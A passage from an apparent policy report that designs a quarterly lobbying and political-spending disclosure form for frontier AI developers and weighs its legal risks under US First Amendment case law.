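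The grades may also depend on who is judging, and one of the seven panellists runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The top grade requires a company to advocate stronger safety and accountability standards, and the lowest is for companies whose messages undermine safety regulation. That makes sense for a safety index, but a developer that opposed a badly drafted safety bill for good reasons could lose marks. If each company stated its own position on a public form, as Meta does in its German entry, readers who disagree with the institute could judge for themselves.

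*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known academic index of openness in the AI industry, does not cover lobbying or political spending. It scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, most of them about training data, computing power, testing and use. The closest indicators concern a developer's largest government contracts, its commitments to governments and its coordination with them after releasing a model.

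The index is useful here mainly as evidence about voluntary disclosure. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. New indicators and a different set of companies may explain some of the fall, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they once gave. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored much higher, so the scores partly reflect companies' effort. A developer could just as easily stop publishing a voluntary report on its lobbying, perhaps in the year when the report would reveal the most.

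The table includes the LDA for comparison.

| Scheme | Who files | How often | Money | Meetings | Positions | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US LDA | Lobbying firms; organisations with their own lobbyists | Quarterly | Total to the nearest $10,000 | Houses of Congress and agencies only | No | US attorney's office in Washington |
| Britain | Consultant lobbyists only | Quarterly | No | No; departments list ministers' meetings | No | Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists |
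| Ireland | Most companies that lobby, and others | Three times a year | No | Officials' names; number in bands | Intended result | Standards in Public Office Commission |
| Canada | Consultants; companies whose staff together pass a time threshold | Monthly for arranged conversations | No | Date and official's name | Subject only | Commissioner of Lobbying, who refers offences to the police |
| Germany | Companies that lobby regularly or hire lobbyists, and others | Yearly; papers each quarter | Total in €10,000 steps | No; recipients of papers in general terms | Aims and main papers | Director of the Bundestag |
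| Austria | Companies with their own lobbyists | Yearly | Whether above €100,000 | No | No | Administrative fines |
| EU Transparency Register | Organisations that want access | Yearly | Total in bands | Commission lists senior staff's meetings | Laws and policies followed | Joint secretariat, by removal |
| EU sustainability standard | Large companies that judge the subject material | Yearly | Political contributions | No | Main positions, in brief | Auditors and national authorities |
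| AI Safety Index | Nobody; the institute gathers evidence | About twice a year | Some gifts reported in the press | No | Yes, as the institute found them | Nobody |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Developers that choose to; researchers cover the rest | Yearly | No | No | No | Nobody |

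## What would a quarterly report written for AI developers contain?

The developer report described here is one possible design, meant to show what each frontier developer spends to influence public policy in the United States and what it asks officials to do. The design starts from the LDA's forms, takes its definition of a developer from recent laws on frontier AI, and borrows a few fields from state and foreign registers.

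### Which companies would file

The LDA requires a company to file based on how one employee spends their time, while frontier AI laws apply based on a company's models and finances. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation. A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

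New York's RAISE Act uses the same two tests (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley).

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed thresholds of any federal bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced it on 23 July. The bill has three tiers and adds a test of how much a company spends on AI development (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

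| Law or bill | Test | What the company then owes |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | An employee makes more than one lobbying contact and lobbies for 20 per cent of their time; the company's lobbying costs exceed $16,000 a quarter | Quarterly lobbying reports |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, all frontier developers | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A report on each new model; reports of serious incidents |
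| SB 53 and RAISE Act, large developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Also a published safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The same model test, plus revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | A safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same model test, plus revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

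A company can drop out of the lobbying register by rearranging its employees' work, but it couldn't get back under a threshold for training compute once it had trained a model that crossed it. Computing power is harder for outsiders to check than revenue, though. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put only three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That is probably too few, since outsiders can make good estimates only when a developer reveals enough about its training. A duty to file would therefore have to rest on the company's own declaration, with a penalty for a false one.

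Revenue tests have a different weakness, which is that they can exempt well-funded companies with nothing to sell. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, set a revenue minimum of $50 million even for its lowest tier, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that this would exempt Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, for example. The FRONTIER Act removed the minimum for its lowest tier but kept it for the others. Under that act, a company that had raised $3 billion, spent $1.2 billion on training and sold nothing would have to report on its models but would not have to register, although it could afford a large gift to a super PAC.

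One solution is to require a company to meet only one of the financial tests. A company would file a developer report if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, had either earned $500 million in a year or spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, the company's proposal for a safety disclosure law, would similarly use either revenue or research spending to exempt small companies.

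SB 53 tests a company's revenue for the previous calendar year, so a company whose annual revenue first reached $500 million in 2026 becomes a large developer only in January 2027. If a developer report used the same rule, that company could spend any amount on the 2026 midterms without filing a report. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this delay by applying its tests on the first day of every month.

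### What the AI laws already make developers disclose

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to summarise the results when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The risk summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

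New York requires the same safety frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither state's AI law requires developers to report their lobbying, campaign donations or meetings with officials.

New York's ownership statement is the nearest thing to a political disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to give the state all the names under which it does business, its offices and, if it is privately held, everyone who has owned at least 5 per cent of it in the past five years. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. If it also published the statements, someone searching the federal lobbying register could use the business names to find, for example, a company that files as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC".

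Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), New York's regulator may consider adding reporting requirements that would help "safety and transparency". But the law's examples concern incidents and safety plans, so a rule on political spending would probably face a legal challenge.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has a similar ownership statement. Its one rule on financial influence requires the licensed organisations that assess the largest developers to report their own funding sources. The developers have no equivalent duty. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists no requirement to report political spending.

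*Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the earlier draft, does not mention one either. DLA Piper has also lobbied for OpenAI. Anthropic's proposal covers only safety.

Congress has moved quickly since then without passing anything. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three serious proposals:

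- the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy that would put government testers inside AI companies;
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a licence before a company released an advanced model;
- a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Neither Hashim and colleagues nor *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions a duty to report political spending, though a summary can leave out a minor clause.

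### Which fields to keep, change and add

A developer report could reuse several LD-2 fields, which the companies already know how to fill in, and make the following changes.

| Field | Treatment | What the developer would report |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign interests and lobbyists' convictions | Keep | The same as now |
| Lobbyists' names and past government jobs | Keep | The same, with the jobs listed every quarter |
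| Company name | Change | Every name that the company and its affiliates use |
| Issues | Change | Each bill, draft or rule, with the date of the version |
| Government bodies contacted | Change | Each office and the number of meetings, whoever spoke for the company |
| Total expenses | Change | Separate subtotals, calculated in the same way by every company |
| Outside lobbying firms | Add | Each firm's name and fee |
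| State lobbying | Add | Spending in each state |
| Advertising on public policy | Add | Amount, subject and final recipient of the money |
| Election gifts | Add | Recipient, date and amount |
| Association dues and policy grants | Add | Recipient, amount and any limit on how it may use the money |
| Position | Add | Support or opposition, and the change the company wants |

Separate subtotals would end the choice between Method A and Method C. Readers could use the federal lobbying line alone or add the lines for state lobbying and advertising. Naming each outside firm and its fee would also let people match the company's report to the firms' own, making them less likely to count the same money twice.

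Readers would probably learn the most new information from the position field. Bills in both California and New York at one stage required developers to hire outside evaluators, but lawmakers removed the requirement. CSIS mentions fierce opposition in New York and links the fate of such clauses to industry opposition. Neither state's lobbying reports show which developers asked for the removal. A developer report could require each company to choose its position from a short list, with options such as "support if amended", and to name the provision it wanted to change. If companies didn't have to name the provision, one could report that it supports a bill while working to remove the bill's main requirement.

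Bills also change too fast for a bill number to identify what a company lobbied on. The Great American AI Act was an unnumbered discussion draft in June. In July its provisions on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925. By December Trahan had a revised version. A company might have supported one of these and opposed the next, so its position would mean little without the date of the text.

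For meetings, the report could name the office instead of the individual. An entry such as "Office of Senator X, two meetings" would show voters whom the company had lobbied without naming a junior aide. The report would cover meetings and calls arranged in advance, as in Canada, including those held by executives who don't count as lobbyists. The company would have to collect this information from executives' calendars every quarter, which would be tedious but not difficult.

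Reportable grants are harder to define. A developer may pay a university to study how neural networks work and a think tank to write about federal regulation, sometimes under the same programme. Listing only grants for work on public policy would exclude most technical research, but the company would decide which grants qualified. A simpler rule would be to list every grant above, say, $50,000 to an organisation that publishes on AI policy, and state the purpose of each. The list would include some harmless research, which readers could recognise from the description.

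A quarterly timetable is too slow for election gifts. If a developer gave $5 million to a super PAC on 1 October 2026, its report for that quarter would be due on 20 January 2027, 11 weeks after the midterms. The super PAC's own filing to the Federal Election Commission would reveal the donor sooner. Developers would need to file a separate notice within a day or two of making a large gift near an election, as California already requires for some contributions.

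The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate could receive the reports, as they now do for lobbying reports. Filing with the Commerce Department would be riskier if it housed a new regulator with power over developers, as the December bills propose. The same officials could then penalise a company for mistakes in its account of how it had lobbied against them.

### Contacts that aren't lobbying

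A frontier developer deals with the government for many reasons besides trying to change policy. It may sell models to agencies, run classified projects, let government testers examine a model, report accidents or answer questions from people writing a law. A requirement to report all contact with officials as lobbying would cover these activities too.

A definition of lobbying that included technical warnings to agencies could make a careful company look like an aggressive lobbyist. Suppose two developers each spend $300,000 a quarter on ordinary lobbying, and one also spends $200,000 of its researchers' time warning agencies that its new model can break into common software. That company would report $500,000, while the one that kept quiet would report $300,000. Journalists ranking the two by lobbying spending would put the company that gave the warning first. Its lawyers might also insist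 on approving every technical call, since each would have to appear in a public filing. Nobody knows how much this would deter companies, but the potential harm is serious because much of their cooperation with agencies is voluntary.

Under a June 2026 order, companies may choose to give the government access to their models before release. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

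Dividing contacts into separate categories might avoid most of the problem. Only contacts intended to influence policy would count towards the lobbying total, and developers would report other contacts separately.

For safety testing, the company would disclose that it had a testing agreement, with whom and since when, but not each conversation. Under the SAFE AI draft, government testers would work inside the companies, so a count of meetings would be meaningless. Because testers may also advise on rules, whether a conversation counts as lobbying should depend more on its subject than on the official's job. An engineer who tells CAISI that a test score is too high because the model had seen the questions before is making a technical point, but one who argues that federal standards should allow a higher score is lobbying.

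Incident reports would have to stay out of the quarterly report completely, because an entry such as "Office of Emergency Services, one contact, 14 August" could reveal an incident that SB 53 lets the state keep confidential. Beginning in 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without company names. If a developer later asked legislators to narrow the definition of an incident, it would report that as lobbying.

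The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts written answers to officials' questions but not answers given by telephone. A developer report could exempt both and list them as "requested technical help", with the office and the topic. The company would keep a record of each request so that auditors could check that the official had asked.

An invitation to comment on a bill is different from a factual question. When Beyer released the SAFE AI outline in November, he said its drafters still wanted input from experts and "constructive feedback". A developer that replied with suggested wording would be trying to influence the bill, even though its sponsors had asked for comments, so it would need to report the contact and the position it took.

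**Sales.** The developer report would list sales meetings separately, because otherwise a company with a large federal sales team would seem to be lobbying heavily on AI regulation. Some of these meetings already count as lobbying under the LDA. Sales and policy lobbying can overlap, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models. A company that negotiated its own contract terms would report the talks as sales, but if it also asked the department to change its general policy, it would report both sales and policy lobbying.

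**Classified work.** Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may delay publishing its report on a confidentially deployed model if it sends the report to the Commerce Department immediately. Similarly, a developer could file a sealed annex on classified contacts and publish only the fact that the annex exists. For anything removed from the public version, the developer could follow SB 53, which requires it to describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

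The report must also exclude employees who contact officials on their own behalf rather than for the company. If a company had to list every conversation between its staff and the government, it would have a reason to ask employees whom they had spoken to and could use the answers to identify whistleblowers. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, and the Great American AI Act would have protected people who reported violations of federal AI law.

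Companies could hide lobbying in these categories. A company might call a briefing technical after spending 50 minutes on how a model works and ten on why a bill is unworkable. A simple rule would count the whole meeting as a policy contact if it included any request about a law or policy. Companies would sometimes break the rule, and auditors would find some violations only by asking the officials who attended. Even so, a category that required companies to name the office and the topic would make them disclose more than they must under the LDA's exemptions now.

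### When a model drafts the letter

The lobbying register measures effort mainly through people's time and pay. Both measures become less reliable when an AI model does the research and writing, and AI developers have better access to such models than anyone else.

In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) gave an OpenAI model summaries of bills in Congress and companies' descriptions of their own businesses, and asked whether each bill was relevant to the company. The model was right on 75.1 per cent of 485 examples, a modest result, since answering "no" every time would have been right on 70.9 per cent. The previous version of the model was right on only 52.2 per cent.

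For relevant bills, the model also wrote a letter to the sponsor. Its letter for Alkermes, a drug company, supported a bill that would let the government negotiate drug prices, a position Alkermes presumably would not have wanted. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and that the letter should give other reasons for its requests. The new letter still praised the bill but included a request that negotiated prices reflect the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing.

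The paper is mainly of historical interest because the model it tested is long out of date. Nay expected companies to reduce human supervision of this work as models improved, and asked how lobbying disclosure law should change but didn't propose an answer. Nay also thought cheap drafting could help nonprofits and individuals who can't afford lobbyists.

More recent evidence of AI-generated influence, such as the apparently company-funded news site that *The Closing Window* describes, concerns public opinion rather than letters to officials. The LD-2 does not show how much of a company's lobbying material a model wrote, so outsiders can't tell how common the practice is at AI developers.

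A developer that used a model for lobbying work could report much lower spending for the same output. Suppose it wants to send each of the 535 members of Congress a different briefing on how a bill would affect their state or district. If a policy analyst spent eight hours on each, the work would take 4,280 hours, or more than eight people working full-time for a quarter. At $200 an hour, including overheads, it would cost $856,000. If a model wrote the briefings and one person spent ten hours on instructions and checks, the staff cost would be $2,000. The company's reported spending would be $854,000 lower, apart from whatever it recorded for computing.

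Automation could also remove someone from the register. An employee who spends 120 hours a quarter on lobbying, or about 23 per cent of their time, meets the 20 per cent test. If 60 of those hours go on research and drafting, and a model reduces them to ten, the total falls to 70 hours, or 13 per cent. The employee could then attend all the same meetings without counting as a lobbyist. If no one else at the company met the test, it could stop filing under the LDA.

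It would be better for a developer's report to count what officials receive than to put a dollar value on the model's work. The company would report how many offices it had written to and how many it had met about each bill, and whether any system had sent messages to officials without a person checking each one. A dollar value could be based on the price customers pay for the same use, rather than the company's own lower cost, but prices for AI models fall quickly, so the reported amount would keep shrinking for the same volume of work.

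A box for "drafted with AI" would be less useful. Almost every company would soon tick it, and a reader couldn't tell whether AI had corrected a comma or written a letter that nobody at the company had read. Payments to super PACs, associations and think tanks don't have this problem, because the amount is the same whether or not the company uses AI to write its letters.

### A completed report

Suppose the invented developer from the earlier example also gave $5 million to a super PAC and $300,000 to think tanks in the same quarter. It has no federal contracts, so the super PAC gift is legal. The money section of its report might look like this.

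| Category | Amount | Share of total | Details in the report |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Federal lobbying | $367,000 | 5% | Own staff and travel, $217,000; two outside firms, $52,000 and $38,000; named associations, $60,000 |
| State lobbying | $400,000 | 6% | California, $250,000; New York, $150,000 |
| Advertising on public policy | $1,000,000 | 14% | Subject of the campaign and the companies that made and ran the advertisements |
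| Election gifts | $5,000,000 | 71% | Name of the super PAC and date of the gift |
| Policy grants | $300,000 | 4% | Two think tanks, $150,000 each, with the purpose of each grant |
| **Total** | **$7,067,000** | **100%** | |

For the same quarter's spending, the company would report $370,000 on an LD-2 using Method A, about 5 per cent of the total. Under Method C it would report $1.72 million, or $6.72 million if it decided that the tax definition required including the super PAC gift.

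The $7.07 million total is less useful than its parts. A think tank grant and an election gift serve different purposes, and adding them together could encourage misleading rankings, as pollution reports did when they added up pounds of different chemicals. Publishing only the subtotals might be wiser, although journalists would certainly add them up.

These few entries show how the section on contacts could work, though a real one would be longer. The company, positions and meetings are all imaginary.

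| Subject | Position or type of contact | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced on 23 July: outside assessments of very large developers | Support if amended: one report a year instead of at least one every six months | Six House members' offices, nine meetings, three with the chief executive |
| New York's rules under the RAISE Act | Support if amended: accept incident reports in California's format | Department of Financial Services, two meetings |
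| Federal rules on exports of AI chips | Oppose: fewer licences for sales to allied countries | An assistant secretary's office at the Commerce Department, four meetings |
| How to measure the computing power used in training | Requested technical help | House committee staff, one call |
| Testing before release | Safety testing under an unpaid agreement | CAISI, throughout the quarter |

The LD-2 could cover the first and third rows by listing only "House of Representatives" and "Department of Commerce", without stating the company's position. The developer report would show a voter in one of the six districts that the company had lobbied their representative and what it wanted. It would not show how the representative replied or whether the meetings had any effect.

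### How a developer could still avoid disclosure

The simplest way to keep the gift out of the report would be for someone else to make it. If the invented developer's president gave the $5 million personally, the company's total would fall to $2.07 million and its report would show no election spending. The super PAC would still have to name the president as a donor, but readers would have to connect the president with the company themselves. Federal law bars the company from reimbursing a donor for such a gift, but it doesn't stop the company from paying its president a high salary.

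The definition of an affiliate determines which personal gifts a report would cover. In New York's AI law, an affiliate is a "person" who controls the developer, and "person" includes individuals. If a developer report used the same wording and covered affiliates' gifts, it would probably include Mark Zuckerberg's, because he holds more than half the votes at Meta. It would not include Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future, because he is OpenAI's president but does not control the company alone.

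The FRONTIER Act as introduced requires an affiliate to be an "entity", which appears to exclude individuals. The definition also requires control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that would leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, presumably by mistake.

Congress could require a separate list of large gifts by directors, senior executives and anyone who owns at least 5 per cent of the company, the ownership threshold in New York's statement. That would include Brockman, but an investor with 4 per cent could still give any amount without being listed. Listing these gifts separately from the company's own would at least prevent gifts by someone like Elon Musk from dominating the company's totals.

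A developer could also give to a nonprofit that spends money on its behalf. The report would show the $5 million, the recipient and any restriction, such as "for public education only". It would not show what the nonprofit did with its other donors' money, or what a second nonprofit did with a grant from the first. Requiring the developer to name the final recipient would work for advertising it ordered itself, but would be much harder to apply to an unrestricted gift, because the developer may not know how the nonprofit will spend it.

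A developer could still delay disclosure by making its largest political gifts before starting the training run that would put it over the law's computing-power threshold. The law could require newly covered developers to list their political gifts from the previous two years, a full federal election cycle, but the public might not see that list until after the election.

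## Would a duty on AI developers alone be lawful and fair?

The First Amendment protects political speech and the right to petition the government, so a developer could challenge a compulsory report in court. Under existing precedent, Congress could probably require figures for direct lobbying and election donations. Its power to require disclosure of policy positions and grants is much more doubtful. No court seems to have decided whether Congress may demand such a report from only one industry.

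### What the courts have upheld

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Harriss* (1954), concerned the 1946 lobbying act. Prosecutors had charged several people with failing to register or report while they tried to influence laws on farm prices. Some of the money involved paid people to talk to members of Congress, and some paid for a campaign to get others to write letters. The Court upheld the act by five votes to three. Chief Justice Warren wrote that Congress wanted to know only "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much". A developer would give the same facts in the federal lobbying section of its report.

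The Court limited the act to direct communication with Congress, including letter campaigns that lobbyists organised, so that it would not be unconstitutionally vague. It left out appeals to the general public, without deciding whether Congress could have covered them. Justice Douglas wrote in dissent that requiring people to register before publishing an article or advertisement about a bill would raise a "considerable question" under the First Amendment. *Harriss* therefore gives much less support to the field for advertising on public policy.

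The Supreme Court set out the modern test for disclosure laws in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which struck down limits on campaign spending but upheld the duty to disclose who gave and spent the money. Under this test, called "exacting scrutiny", the government must show that the information it demands is substantially related to an important public interest, and that the interest is strong enough to justify the burden. The Court accepted that voters have an interest in knowing where campaign money comes from.

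In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Comm'n* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court freed companies to spend unlimited sums on elections but upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one. The majority reasoned that disclosure would help shareholders judge whether a company's political speech served its business and help citizens judge politicians. It refused to limit disclosure to advertisements that tell people how to vote. But the advertisements in the case named a candidate shortly before a primary, so the ruling supports requiring disclosure of a super PAC gift more clearly than disclosure of a year-round campaign about AI regulation.

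Later challenges to election disclosure have mostly failed. An Alaska law requires people who give $2,000 or more in a year to certain political groups to report the gifts themselves, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Denies Free Speech Fight Over Campaign Disclosures* (2024). The law closely parallels a developer report because the giver must report as well as the recipient. A month earlier, the Court had left in place a San Francisco rule requiring campaign advertisements to name their top three donors and, if one of those is a committee, that committee's top two donors (Campaign Legal Center's *Denial of Certiorari*). Declining a case sets no national precedent, but both laws remain in force.

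The closest precedent for the developer report is the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009). The association challenged the LDA rule on when a trade group must name members that fund and help plan its lobbying. It had more than 11,000 members, kept its full membership list confidential and said that hundreds of them gave enough to exceed the spending threshold. The court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, and upheld the rule.

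The association had demanded studies showing why established groups like itself should have to disclose more. The judges replied that the case for transparency in government is a value judgment, which Congress may make without such proof. A court would therefore probably not strike down a reporting duty on developers because of the limited evidence that lobbying registers change behaviour, although that limited evidence matters a great deal to whether the reports are worth having.

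The association also said its members feared boycotts, lawsuits and mob violence. It cited five newspaper articles and one lawsuit, but none showed that a member had been harmed because of the association's lobbying. The judges contrasted this evidence with that of the Alabama branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which in 1958 won the right to keep its members' names secret after showing that exposed members had lost jobs and faced threats. A developer would need similar evidence to win an exemption.

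### Grants and the 2021 ruling on donors

The main obstacle to a broad report is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give the state attorney general, in confidence, the names and addresses of their major donors. The state said the lists helped it detect fraud, but it did not use them to start investigations. The Court struck the rule down by six votes to three for all charities, not only the two that had sued. The majority held that a disclosure rule need not be the least restrictive option, but the government must tailor it narrowly to its purpose. It found that administrative convenience was not enough to justify California's rule.

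A requirement to list every grant above $50,000 to an organisation that publishes on AI policy would be vulnerable to challenge as too broad. It would be meant to expose political influence, but it would also cover a grant for a university's research into how neural networks work. Requiring a company to list every association to which it pays dues would raise a milder version of the same problem. The D.C. Circuit approved a narrower requirement, to name the members who help direct an association's lobbying.

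The 2021 decision should do less damage to lobbying and election disclosure rules. The D.C. Circuit had already found the LDA rule narrowly tailored, under a test at least as demanding as the one the Supreme Court later applied to charities. *S. 3991* (2026), a U.S. Senate campaign finance bill, states in its findings that the charity case did not involve election disclosure and left the earlier rulings intact. That reading is reasonable, though the bill's sponsors have an interest in it.

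### Can the government make a company state its position?

Courts are more lenient about some compulsory statements by businesses. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee" cases to warn that losing clients might still owe costs. Courts uphold such rules if the required statement is factual and uncontroversial, concerns what the business is selling, and is reasonably related to a legitimate public interest.

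California is relying on this line of cases to defend AB 2013, the law that makes AI developers summarise their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, found that the law probably regulated only commercial speech because it informed people who might buy or use a model (excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But he also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", though not a likelihood (quoted in MLex, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

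Even if California fully wins its defense of AB 2013, its data disclosure law, the ruling would do little to support requiring AI developers to report their political spending and contact with government. The state's attorney general told the appeals court that AB 2013 helps consumers choose between models and is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the case, likewise argued for a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products. But customers learn almost nothing about a product from a company's $5 million gift to a super PAC or its view of a Senate bill.

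Two other cases suggest that the position field is legally risky. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, post notices about state services that included abortion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a law requiring large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The judges held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made companies express views on contested subjects, and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny.

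A developer could argue that making it tick a box marked "oppose" forces it to take a view. The government's best reply would be that the company has already told officials what it wants, so the form only records a fact about its lobbying. *Harriss* gives this reply some support. In that case the Supreme Court upheld a section of the 1946 lobbying act that required each paid lobbyist to list "the proposed legislation he is employed to support or oppose". But that wording does not clearly require lobbyists to say which side they are on, and nobody argued the point. Congress could reduce the legal risk by asking only for positions that a company has already put to officials.

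The newest ruling on compulsory corporate reports also treated parts of a law differently. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the more interpretive reports of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). Because the court allowed figures on a company's own conduct, the ruling is encouraging for a requirement that developers report what they spent, though a decision on emissions may not apply to political disclosures.

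### Could the Supreme Court change its mind about lobbying?

Some lawyers want the Supreme Court to abandon *Harriss*. The Institute for Free Speech (2025) urged it to do so in a brief supporting Michael Quinn Sullivan, whom a Texas court had treated as a lobbyist for emailing legislators on behalf of his small nonprofit. The institute argued that Texas might also have made Alexander Hamilton register for distributing the *Federalist Papers* if James Madison had reimbursed him. In its view, the 1954 decision rests on the convenience of elected officials, which the 2021 charity case ruled out as a justification, and officials have the time and staff to judge arguments for themselves. It also argued that campaign disclosure helps voters decide how to vote, but that the public has no general interest in knowing who talks to officials.

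The Court declined to hear the case on 2 June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Sullivan v. Texas Ethics Commission*. A frontier developer with professional lobbyists would be a less sympathetic challenger than Sullivan. But if the Court overruled *Harriss*, both the LDA and the safest part of the developer report would lose their main legal support.

### A rule for one industry

Courts are suspicious of laws that burden some speakers and spare others. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The tax exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink, so only 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers owed any in 1974. A reporting duty on AI developers alone would similarly apply to perhaps ten of the thousands of companies that lobby. The Court also said in *Citizens United* that the government may not suppress political speech because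 the speaker is a company, but it was discussing bans on spending, and it upheld disclosure requirements in the same decision.

The D.C. Circuit addressed selective disclosure more directly. The manufacturers suggested that Congress could have limited the rule to groups that had registered only in the past two or three years. The judges answered that this would create a "problem of selectivity" by burdening new voices more than established ones, and might be unlawful. AI developers could quote that passage, because OpenAI and Anthropic are newer to Washington than the oil and drug companies that would not have to file.

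The same opinion also supports a duty on AI developers alone, because the judges held that a law need not cover everyone it could sensibly cover and that Congress may close one gap at a time. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court accepted that a special rule for one kind of speaker need not face the strictest test if some special characteristic of that speaker's medium justifies it. In that case, the characteristic was cable companies' control over which television channels reached their subscribers. Congress would need a comparably specific reason to single out AI developers, and the importance of AI would not be enough.

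Congress has imposed lobbying disclosure on particular industries before. In 1935 it required people who lobbied for large utility holding companies to file statements with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in 1936 it imposed a similar duty on lobbyists for shipping companies that had federal contracts under a subsidy law. It did not cover lobbyists in general until the 1946 act. The utility and shipping industries had close financial or regulatory ties to the government, as AI developers increasingly do. But Congress wrote the LDA to replace such separate rules with one law for everybody.

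Putting the two lines of cases together gives a rough order of legal risk, assuming that Congress could justify singling out developers at all.

| Part of the developer report | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying costs, lobbyists and outside firms | Lowest | The courts have upheld similar duties since 1954 |
| The company's election gifts | Low | Voters' interest in the source of election money is well established |
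| Offices lobbied | Low to moderate | Goes further than the LDA but still concerns direct lobbying |
| State lobbying | Moderate | States already collect much of this, so the federal interest is weaker |
| Sales, safety testing and technical help | Moderate | These contacts do not try to change policy |
| Advertising on public policy | Moderate | The 1954 decision left out appeals to the public |
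| Association dues | Moderate to high | Includes members who play no part in the lobbying |
| Positions on bills | High | May count as compelled opinion |
| Executives' gifts outside elections | High | Disclosure burdens individuals more than companies |
| Policy grants, and the donors behind nonprofits | Highest | Covers much activity that has nothing to do with lobbying |

A careful drafter would put the disclosure fields most open to legal challenge in separate sections and add a severability clause, which tells a court that strikes down one part of a law to keep the rest. A developer that won a challenge to the rule on disclosing grants could then still have to report its lobbying costs.

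### The case for treating developers differently

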